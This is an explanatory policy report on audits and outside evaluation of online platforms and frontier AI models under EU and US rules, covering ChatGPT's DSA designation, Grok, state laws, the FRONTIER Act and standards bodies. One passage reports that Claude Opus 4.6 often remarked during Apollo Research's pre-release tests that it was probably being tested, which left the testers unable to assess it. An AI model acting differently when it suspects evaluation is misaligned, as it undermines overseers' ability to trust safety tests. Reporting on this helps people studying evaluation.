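| Rule | Who is covered | Outside examination | What the public gets | Status in December 2026 |
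|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Services the Commission has designated | Compulsory every year, with a legal right of access | Risk assessment, audit report and the company's reply, with redactions | In force, but not yet for ChatGPT |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Expected of companies that signed the code, with exceptions | Summaries, where necessary | In force |
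| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Voluntary | A safety framework and a report on each new model | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Voluntary | Much the same documents | Begins January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same companies as in California | Compulsory every year | The same documents and a redacted audit report | Begins January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
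| FRONTIER Act (US federal bill) | Developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI in three years | Compulsory, with licensed examiners for the largest | Redacted audit reports | Not passed |

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT has been able to search the web for years, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI has treated it as a search engine in its DSA reports since 2024. OpenAI counted 159.1 million monthly EU users of the search function, about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

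According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the stricter duties apply to ChatGPT by January 2027. OpenAI's first risk assessment is due when those duties begin, and the auditor has about a year from then to finish the first report. OpenAI may take up to three more months to publish it, so the public might not be able to read it until early 2028. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times.

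ChatGPT's audit will be narrower than Facebook's, because duties such as answering people's notices apply to services that host users' posts. Its auditor will deal mainly with systemic risks, transparency reports, researchers' access to data and advertising. Shortly before the designation, OpenAI announced that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe, so OpenAI will need a public repository of those advertisements. Much of the audit will concern systemic-risk duties, for which auditors have so far mostly checked whether companies followed procedures.

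It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. A 15-year-old who asks it how to lose ten kilos in a month may not notice whether it searches the web before answering. If it does, the answer clearly comes from the designated search engine, but if it answers from the model alone, the answer comes from the chat function, whose legal status is unsettled.

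There is a good case for including both search and chat. The designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and OpenAI must assess its service's "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine think could include chat. They add that OpenAI would have to look at the underlying model anyway, since the model's training data and ranking of sources affect what people find when they search.

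The best precedent for a narrower audit is a weak one: Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. Snapchat's messages come from other people, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers whether or not it has searched the web. An auditor who examined only the model's role in search would also miss long conversations about loneliness or suicide, in which ChatGPT may have no reason to search. OpenAI will first decide the scope when it writes its risk assessment, and the auditor will have to accept or challenge that decision.

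Designation also gives eligible researchers a right to ChatGPT's public data, but that right may be of little use because most of ChatGPT's answers, unlike posts on X, are visible only to the user who asked. Researchers who want to study real conversations will need to use the slower procedure for non-public data.

### Grok and other chatbots inside platforms

A generative system can also come under the DSA as part of a platform the Commission has already designated, and the test case is Grok, X's chatbot. The platform's risk assessments and yearly audit should then cover the system.

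X left Grok out of all three of its risk reports. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found that Grok comes in three variants, so a company could argue about each one separately. The reports also treated the protection of minors mostly as a question of age checks and children's access to X, which overlooks children who have never used X but whose photographs an adult uploads.

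Staffing was another warning sign. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of the year. The DSA lets auditors interview staff, so an auditor who had treated Grok as part of X could have found out how small the team was before the scandal.

The Commission had not reached a decision in its investigation by 3 December. If it decides that Grok is part of X or a related system, other platforms will find it harder to leave out their own chatbots. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect this month, but Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions will help much if regulators don't enforce the existing ones. A ban also doesn't give auditors access to a company's logs, so someone still has to discover the violation.

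### The AI Act's code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates the model, whatever product uses it. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training has used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

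The safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, calls for developers to use outside testers, though the Act does not require this. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Grok's developer, xAI, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

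Under the code, qualified independent evaluators must test a model for systemic risks in addition to the company's own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The company can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process.
- The company looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

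The exception for safer models makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. It should rarely apply to a company's most capable new model, but the company itself makes the safety comparison. The exception for companies that cannot find evaluators could become important because few organisations do this work. If a company offered poor terms and no evaluator accepted them, the AI Office would have to work out whether there was a real shortage.

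The code doesn't define the "appropriate" access that evaluators must get, but its requirements after release are more specific. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable public models, to the models' chains of thought and to versions with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for safer models. They also promise not to take legal action against these evaluators for testing in good faith and publishing the results. That promise goes further than X's planned protection for researchers, which covers only scraping.

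The AI Office receives much more information than the public. Each signatory sends it a report on the model, with any available reports from outside evaluators or a justification for not having used any. The public is entitled only to a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model for this purpose. An expert appointed this way doesn't depend on the developer for future work.

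### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

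A company could apparently meet SB 53's requirement to disclose the involvement of outside evaluators by stating that there was none. The law gives evaluators no right of access, and lawmakers removed a clause from an earlier draft that would have required yearly audits from 2030. But it does require disclosure by the time a new frontier model is released. In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. A large developer that did the same with a new frontier model today would risk a penalty in California.

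New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, and the act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "substantially harmonized". One difference is the deadline for developers to report a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and Illinois but 15 days in California (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

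Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which calls the duty a significant new obligation. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, they must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

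The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the governor's signature, allows a company to pay its auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking.

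The audit clause is weaker than the DSA's in two ways. It mentions materials but not staff or systems, although an auditor can hardly judge a company's controls without talking to the people who operate them. The company may also redact the copy it gives the state, whereas EU regulators receive DSA audit reports in full.

The penalties may also be too low. A company that fails to get an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues put the price of an audit with moderate assurance at $1 million or more, so a company could lose no money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. Damage to its reputation would probably deter it more than the fine.

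A bigger limitation is that the developer writes the framework it has to follow. One developer might promise to delay any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, while another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". The second would pass an audit more easily. Illinois requires the framework to cover topics such as risk thresholds and the security of model weights, but the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, not whether its thresholds are low enough.

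All three laws also address catastrophes. Illinois and California define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Generating tens of thousands of sexualised images of children would probably not meet that definition.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill would require a yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor, one of two kinds of examiner under the bill, would check whether the developer had followed its own framework and would have a right of access to staff, systems and documents.

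Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their framework and other safety measures were good enough. An earlier draft from June would have required licensed verifiers for all large developers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains.

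The verifier would report to the company and the US Department of Commerce at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether that is enough. X's auditor had no such chance to respond when X declined its main recommendations under the DSA.

Under the bill, the verifier would also have to report within seven days if new information or a change to the model meant that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time after a full one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office.

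The standard the verifier would apply is much less clear. Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking account of the probability and size of both. On a literal reading, a model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss would be $10 billion. Verifiers would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The Department of Commerce could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but two verifiers could still reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

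The developer would still choose and pay its verifier. To counter the resulting pressure to approve models, the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved were found to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the bill would shield licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might take on the work without that protection, though it leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main deterrent to careless approval.

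Congress has not passed the bill. In September, the legislative tracker LegiScan (*US HB9925*) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the AI bills that House committees had approved had reached a full House vote. If the bill became law, it would override the California, New York and Illinois rules on the same subjects, including the Illinois audit requirement.

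### Should evaluators need a licence?

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would periodically assess companies and their models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act. But the evaluators would only have to register with the Department of Commerce, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

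Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The DSA has no licensing system for auditors either, and X's change of auditor gives Bullock's concern some support.

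Supporters of licensing also see it as a way to keep up with the technology. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, says competing verifiers could improve their methods while the government removes those whose work fails. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early.

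A political appointee would be in charge of licensing, and an administration could refuse or revoke a licence because it disliked an evaluator's findings. Licensing could also cause long delays. The department would have to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate before granting a licence, and the duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the first suitable licence. If the department never granted one, the largest developers would need only the ordinary compliance audit. Registration would let evaluators start sooner and make it harder for officials to exclude them.

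A compromise would be to let evaluators start once they register, but have the department inspect their work and publish its findings. This would give some protection against careless audits without delaying all audits until the first licence is issued.

The draft also drew criticism because, to block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had advocated since June. After the backlash, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough". That change would not affect the rules for evaluators.

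### What developers publish by choice

When leading developers release a new model, they usually publish a "system card" that describes the model's abilities, its safeguards and the tests it underwent. System cards often go beyond what the law requires, and many have a section on outside testers. However, developers write these cards themselves, and naming a tester in one doesn't mean that the tester approved the model.

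Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows why the details of outside testing matter. Apollo Research received an early version of the model 12 days before release. It saw no flagrant misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without designing new experiments, which it had no time to do. It therefore gave no formal assessment, the equivalent of an auditor's disclaimer of opinion. Anthropic reported this and warned readers not to treat the testing as evidence either way. Listing Apollo as an outside tester without this explanation would have misled readers.

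Developers may also control what testers say elsewhere. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text first. The report was still detailed, but readers couldn't know what METR would have written without that condition. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would at least require the company to justify each type of redaction in a published audit report.

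Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares companies' disclosures. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
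| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| Average of all 13 companies | 41 |

The average in the previous edition, from May 2024, was 58. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators and the companies covered, so it doesn't prove that each company became more secretive. The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true or the model is safe. A company with excellent safeguards could score 14 by not disclosing them, and IBM's 95 doesn't show that its models are safe. The scores came out before SB 53 took effect, when US disclosure was largely voluntary.

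### Compulsory audits or disclosure alone?

The case for disclosure alone is strongest where qualified auditors are scarce. Companies can publish a safety framework within weeks, and anyone can then criticise it, including rivals, journalists and the company's own staff. Compulsory audits create immediate demand for auditors, and inexperienced firms may meet it with checklists. A clean report from such a firm could reassure the public more than it should. Disclosure laws can also punish lies, because they make companies legally responsible for the statements in their frameworks and reports.

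Outsiders usually can't verify what a company says about its internal work. If a developer writes that it tested a model for three weeks before release, a regulator may not know there is anything to investigate, but an auditor can check the records. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as part of a shift from documenting safety procedures to demonstrating that they work, and notes that South Carolina has introduced audits in its law on designing online services for children.

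Cost is a weak objection for companies this large. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost about 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. The same audit would be a serious burden for a start-up with $5 million in revenue, which is a good reason to keep the thresholds.

The Grok case partly supports each side. X had to publish its risk reports, which let outsiders see that Grok was missing from them, but publication did not fix the omission. X also had to undergo audits, but its second auditor gave no opinion on the risk duties. A compulsory audit would have helped only if the auditor had been willing to say that X's assessment was incomplete.

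## Which standards do auditors work to, and who writes them?

An auditor needs something to measure a company's risk assessment against before calling it incomplete. An audit standard sets out how to plan an audit, gather evidence and word the conclusion. A management standard lists what a well-run company should have in place, such as written procedures, trained staff and regular reviews. A performance standard states what result a system has to achieve. Auditors of platforms and AI systems can choose from several audit and management standards but have hardly any performance standards.

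### How a slow and inaccurate platform can pass

Suppose users send a platform 10,000 reports of illegal posts in a week. The platform has a written procedure for handling them, trains its reviewers and holds a monthly meeting about delays and mistakes. It meets its own target of deciding within seven days for 98% of reports. But it decides only 6,000 within 48 hours, and when independent lawyers recheck a random sample, they disagree with a fifth of the decisions.

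The platform would probably meet a management standard, because it has set a target, measures its performance and discusses the results. An auditor could also follow the audit standard fully and correctly conclude that the platform keeps to its procedure. The platform would fail both requirements of a performance standard that called for 90% of decisions to be made within 48 hours and no more than 5% to be wrong.

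The DSA requires decisions on reports to be "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective" but sets no specific time limit or maximum error rate, so auditors tend to use the company's own figures. A useful performance standard would have to cover both speed and accuracy. A platform that rejected every report within a minute would have a perfect record for speed, but if 4,000 of 10,000 reports were justified, it would get those 4,000 decisions wrong.

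### Standards for auditors

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the main audit standard, ISAE 3000. The board includes people from audit firms and from outside the profession, and a separate public-interest body oversees it. The accountancy profession provides most of the board's money. Anyone can read the standard for free.

The current version has applied since December 2015, years before the DSA. Because it has to suit almost any subject, it contains nothing on how to test a recommender system or how many prompts to send a chatbot. The large accounting firms' industry group filled part of this gap with a position paper and a model report, which are the source of many of the DSA auditors' disclaimers.

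The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) take a different approach, in which the auditors are also checked. Both are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. Experts write the drafts, usually on their employers' time, and the national members vote on them. Their joint standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' management of AI, including the expertise their auditors need. A national accreditation body can check a certifier against these requirements before the certifier checks any company.

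The DSA has no accreditation system for auditors. Adding one would provide an outside check on their competence but do less for their independence, because a company that wants an ISO certificate also chooses and pays its certifier.

Auditors of leading AI developers have no accreditation system of their own either. Brundage and colleagues propose one with several tiers and a separate endorsement for each speciality, so that skill in cybersecurity would not automatically qualify a firm to judge a chatbot's effect on teenagers. They also want standard contract terms that would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor.

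Brundage leads AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that launched in January 2026 to develop standards for such audits. It had raised about $7.5 million by then, including gifts from current and former employees of AI companies. AVERI has no official authority, so its proposals matter only if companies, insurers or lawmakers adopt them. Its paper is free to read. Several co-authors know auditing better than most people, but they work for organisations that could gain business if the standards require more of it, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company.

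### Standards for companies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 and sold by ISO, describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Companies can get a certificate for it, as Anthropic did in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has a working process for identifying and handling risks, but not how often its chatbot gives harmful answers, because the company sets its own objectives.

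The European Commission decided that companies could not use ISO/IEC 42001 to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it explained that "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act, and that their management systems have different purposes. An organisation that designs its management system around its own objectives can treat a lawsuit as the main risk, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

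ISO/IEC 25389 deals more directly with content moderation. ISO's *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025) describes it as a set of recommendations for organisations on managing risks from what people post and do on their services, and on assessing those practices. The 26-page document is free. Tews notes in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety* (2026) that the framework came from the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and other technology companies founded the group in 2021.

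The German internet industry association eco (2026) presents the framework as a shared reference for areas where the DSA leaves companies discretion. An auditor could use it to check whether a platform has overlooked a common practice. But the framework consists of recommendations, so a platform can ignore some of them without breaching it. The companies whose practices it describes also supplied the original text.

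In the US, the most widely used guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in 2023. The framework is taxpayer-funded, free to read and voluntary. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The centre tests models and in February 2026 began an initiative on standards for AI agents.

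California's SB 53 gives such documents some legal weight by requiring large developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards. Public funding avoids dependence on industry but exposes the text to political pressure. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. That change could leave auditors who rely on the framework with less basis for examining election risks.

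### The AI Act's late standards

The EU has gone furthest in turning a vague AI law into checkable requirements. In 2023 the European Commission asked two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for the standards, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

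These standards are for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing, so they don't cover most chatbots and moderation classifiers. They carry more legal weight than an ISO certificate. If the Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators have to prove that the company broke the law.

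The committee fell far behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

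The late standards also delayed parts of the AI Act. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and the preamble on EUR-Lex mentions the delay in standards. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For many of these systems, enforceable rules will arrive 16 months later than first scheduled.

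The first of the standards, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers quality management, including documentation and control throughout a system's life (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a management standard, so a company can satisfy it without reaching any particular error rate.

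The German standards body sells its edition of EN 18286, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for at least €149.80. But the EU's top court ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see standards that form part of EU law, and the Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard on request once it is listed in the Official Journal. A citizen should therefore be able to get the text of EN 18286 free from the Commission, but not the drafts or minutes that would show how the committee developed it.

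| Document | Type | Free to read? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 | Audit | Yes | In use since 2015 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for certifiers | No | Published in July 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management | No | Published in December 2023, unsuitable for the AI Act's quality-management duty |
| ISO/IEC 25389 | Management | Yes | Published in June 2025, recommendations only |
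| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Management | Yes | Voluntary |
| EN 18286 | Management | On sale, but the Commission must disclose it on request | Has legal effect since October 2026 |

### Who sits on the European committee?

JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its members, and under its code of conduct they may not reveal one another's identity or employer without consent. So for its report *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched the internet for people who said they took part, and found 143. It counted 54 who represented corporations and 24 who represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. Deloitte and EY, which audit platforms under the DSA, each had several people on the committee.

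The Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts in a March 2025 questionnaire. Two months before that questionnaire, however, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

Neither count is reliable. People from companies may be more likely to list their committee work on LinkedIn, which would inflate the campaigners' figure. The questionnaire covers only the experts who answered it, and some "independents" may be consultants with industry clients. The Commission can't settle the question, because the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

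Companies also gain influence in ways that a head count doesn't show. A multinational can join the national standards body of every EU country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told the campaigners about a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point, and all turned out to have the same manager. Participants give their time and may also have to pay membership fees to a national body, which is harder for a charity than for a large company such as Microsoft.

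The EU tries to offset this with grants. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. These grants cover all their work on standards, including subjects other than AI. Such groups have had some influence. An association for small businesses leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and ANEC contributed to that standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

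Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's supervision of the process. In a decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

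### Codes of conduct become audit criteria

The DSA can turn a company's voluntary promises into audit criteria. Once the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services endorse a code of conduct that companies have signed, auditors must check each signatory's commitments every year. Two older codes became audit criteria this way in 2025. The code on illegal hate speech was included from the second round of audits. The code on disinformation took effect under the DSA on 1 July 2025 and was included from the third round, for which there is no count of results yet.

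The disinformation code is the more ambitious of the two, with 44 commitments and 128 measures. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) explains that the code also serves as a benchmark for the duty to reduce systemic risks. Auditors could use it to make that duty, one of the DSA's vaguest, more concrete. But companies choose whether to sign and which commitments to accept. X left the code in 2023, and Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not accept the commitments on fact-checking. Auditors can't fail a company for breaching commitments it never accepted, although the Commission may count an unexplained refusal to sign against it.

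The first audits against the hate speech code produced few conclusions. KPMG found the following for the seven audited platforms that had signed it:

| Platform | Result under the hate speech code, 2025 |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Negative |
| LinkedIn | Positive with comments |
| Snapchat | Positive, with a comment on one commitment |
| Facebook and Instagram | No opinion, because of Commission investigations |
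| X | In the audit's scope, but no conclusions |
| TikTok | Not yet included |

Where auditors reached a conclusion on the commitments about terms of use, cooperation and raising awareness, it was positive. The failures and comments all concerned the central commitment to review reports of hate speech and remove what is illegal.

Even there, the auditors seem to have added little to their ordinary DSA work. For YouTube and LinkedIn, they tied their conclusion on this promise to their conclusions on Articles 16(1) and 16(2), which cover how easily people can report a post and what the reporting form asks for. A platform can have a confusing form and excellent reviewers, or the reverse, so YouTube's negative result is weak evidence of how well it judges hate speech. Snapchat's auditor, by contrast, passed the platform on Article 16 but recommended improvements to its Article 16 procedures under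 the code.

### Settled benchmarks or a low bar?

Auditing firms have asked for settled benchmarks since the Commission drafted the DSA audit rules in 2023. Critics fear that industry would help write those benchmarks and set them low.

The audit results give the firms some support. In the second round, auditors reached a negative conclusion on the broad duty to assess systemic risks in only 5% of audit reports, and couldn't conclude in another 18%. On the more specific duty to tell people what happened to their reports, 43% of conclusions were negative. Platforms are unlikely to be that much better at assessing risks to society than at notifying users, so auditors probably find it easier to fail a company when they know exactly what to look for. KPMG also found no consistent way of testing the protection of minors, and it attributes the many comments on systemic risk to the breadth of the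 law. As an auditor, KPMG has an interest in clearer rules, since they make its opinions easier to defend.

Auditors can still reach a firm conclusion on a vague duty if they are willing to explain and defend their reading of it. In the second round of audits, FTI Consulting found that Pornhub had failed its duty to protect minors, before the Commission's guidelines on the subject had become part of the audits.

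The critics' best evidence is about how standards are written. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements, and that standards bodies' focus on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a former participant, said that drafting often begins with a blank page and a call for contributions, so a company with an existing internal policy can shape the text from the start. But industry's preferred text doesn't automatically become the legal one. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, and when it reviewed all the JTC 21 drafts in February 2025, it found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were.

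The hate speech code is one of the few cases in which companies agreed to a numerical target and outsiders measured the result. In the original 2016 code, companies committed to reviewing most valid reports within 24 hours. In the Commission's test rounds, organisations sent in reports and timed the responses. Companies reviewed 40% within a day in 2016 and 90% in 2020, but only 64% in 2022. The target may have helped at first, although Germany also began to threaten platforms with large fines during this period. The 2025 code asks companies to make their best efforts to review at least two-thirds of reports from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours. That is close to the 2022 result and far below the 2020 result, much as the critics would predict. The target also covers only speed, so a platform could meet it with careless decisions.

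Changing who leads the drafting could produce clear benchmarks without leaving them to industry. Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* propose a "twin track", in which the existing bodies would keep writing ordinary technical standards while the Commission could lead the drafting of those that support digital laws. The Commission can already write "common specifications" for the AI Act if the standards prove inadequate, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so.

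Brundage and colleagues would instead let auditors define their own metrics and protect the tests from gaming. Auditors could then update a test as soon as the technology changed, without waiting years for a committee. But a company that chooses its own auditor could pick one with lenient thresholds.

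## How do audit findings reach the public, and what follows from them?

The company that paid for the audit reads the result first. Unless the opinion is wholly positive, the DSA then gives the company a month to adopt an audit implementation report explaining how it will carry out each recommendation. If it declines a recommendation, it must give reasons and describe any other measures it is taking instead.

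Article 42(4) requires the company to send the audit report and its reply to the findings to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where it has its EU base. The company must publish both within three months of receiving the report, along with its risk assessment, its measures against the risks and information about any outside experts it consulted.

### YouTube's second audit

| Date | Step |
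|---|---|
| 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2025 | The audited year |
| 27 August 2025 | EY completes its report |
| About 27 September 2025 | Google's month for adopting its reply ends |
| About 27 November 2025 | Last day for publishing the documents |
| 28 February 2026 | End of the period EY recommended for most repairs |
| About the end of November 2026 | Publication of the next audit, if EY keeps to the same calendar |

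A failure in June 2024 could therefore stay out of public view for nearly 18 months. If YouTube fixed it only after the audited year ended, readers would have to wait another year for an auditor's assessment of the fix.

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responds to EY's audits of YouTube and four other services. EY audited 352 obligations across the five services and reached a negative conclusion on 21. Google fixed 11 of these problems to EY's satisfaction during the audit. Because EY made no recommendation on those 11, the report doesn't discuss them, and readers have to consult the audit reports to learn what went wrong.

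The exchange about trusted flaggers shows how the two documents relate. EY tested ten of their notices to YouTube and found that YouTube had failed to give three of them priority and decide them without undue delay. Because the sample was so small, the true share of mishandled notices could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. EY recommended that YouTube improve its process, and Google answered that it had done so in March 2025 by updating its internal guidance so that notices reached the right reviewers. EY had not tested the new process, and it set no deadline because YouTube had told it that the work was done. Google wrote "N/A" in the part of the Commission's template where the company is supposed to explain why its measure will lead to compliance.

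Other negative conclusions also depended on small samples. When Google Maps, Google Play and Google Shopping reject a notice about illegal content, they must tell the sender how to challenge the decision. EY found this information missing in two of 30 cases, apparently a joint sample for the three services. That is 6.7%, just above EY's materiality threshold of 5%; one case would have fallen below the threshold. In a sample of 30, a service with a true error rate of 2% would have at least two faulty messages about 12% of the time, while one with a rate of 10% would have fewer than two about 18% of the time. One late response to a trusted flagger gave each of the three services another negative conclusion, so six of the 21 negative conclusions rest on three cases.

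Google responded more firmly to some audit findings than to others. It restored a button for reporting illegal e-books and audiobooks in the Google Play app, which had been switched off by accident for about five months. EY found that 23 of the 33 YouTube terms-of-use documents it examined were missing in two official EU languages, and recommended that YouTube publish the missing versions, but Google promised only to "assess those policies" and then act "to the extent necessary and appropriate". The next auditor will have to decide whether that response satisfied the recommendation.

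EY found that all five services complied with the duty to assess systemic risks, but asked Google to keep better records of how it scored each risk, with enough detail for an auditor to repeat the scoring. Google says it has since added more explanation. The recommendation suggests that EY passed the services without being able to fully reproduce the scores from the records it had.

### What a company may leave out

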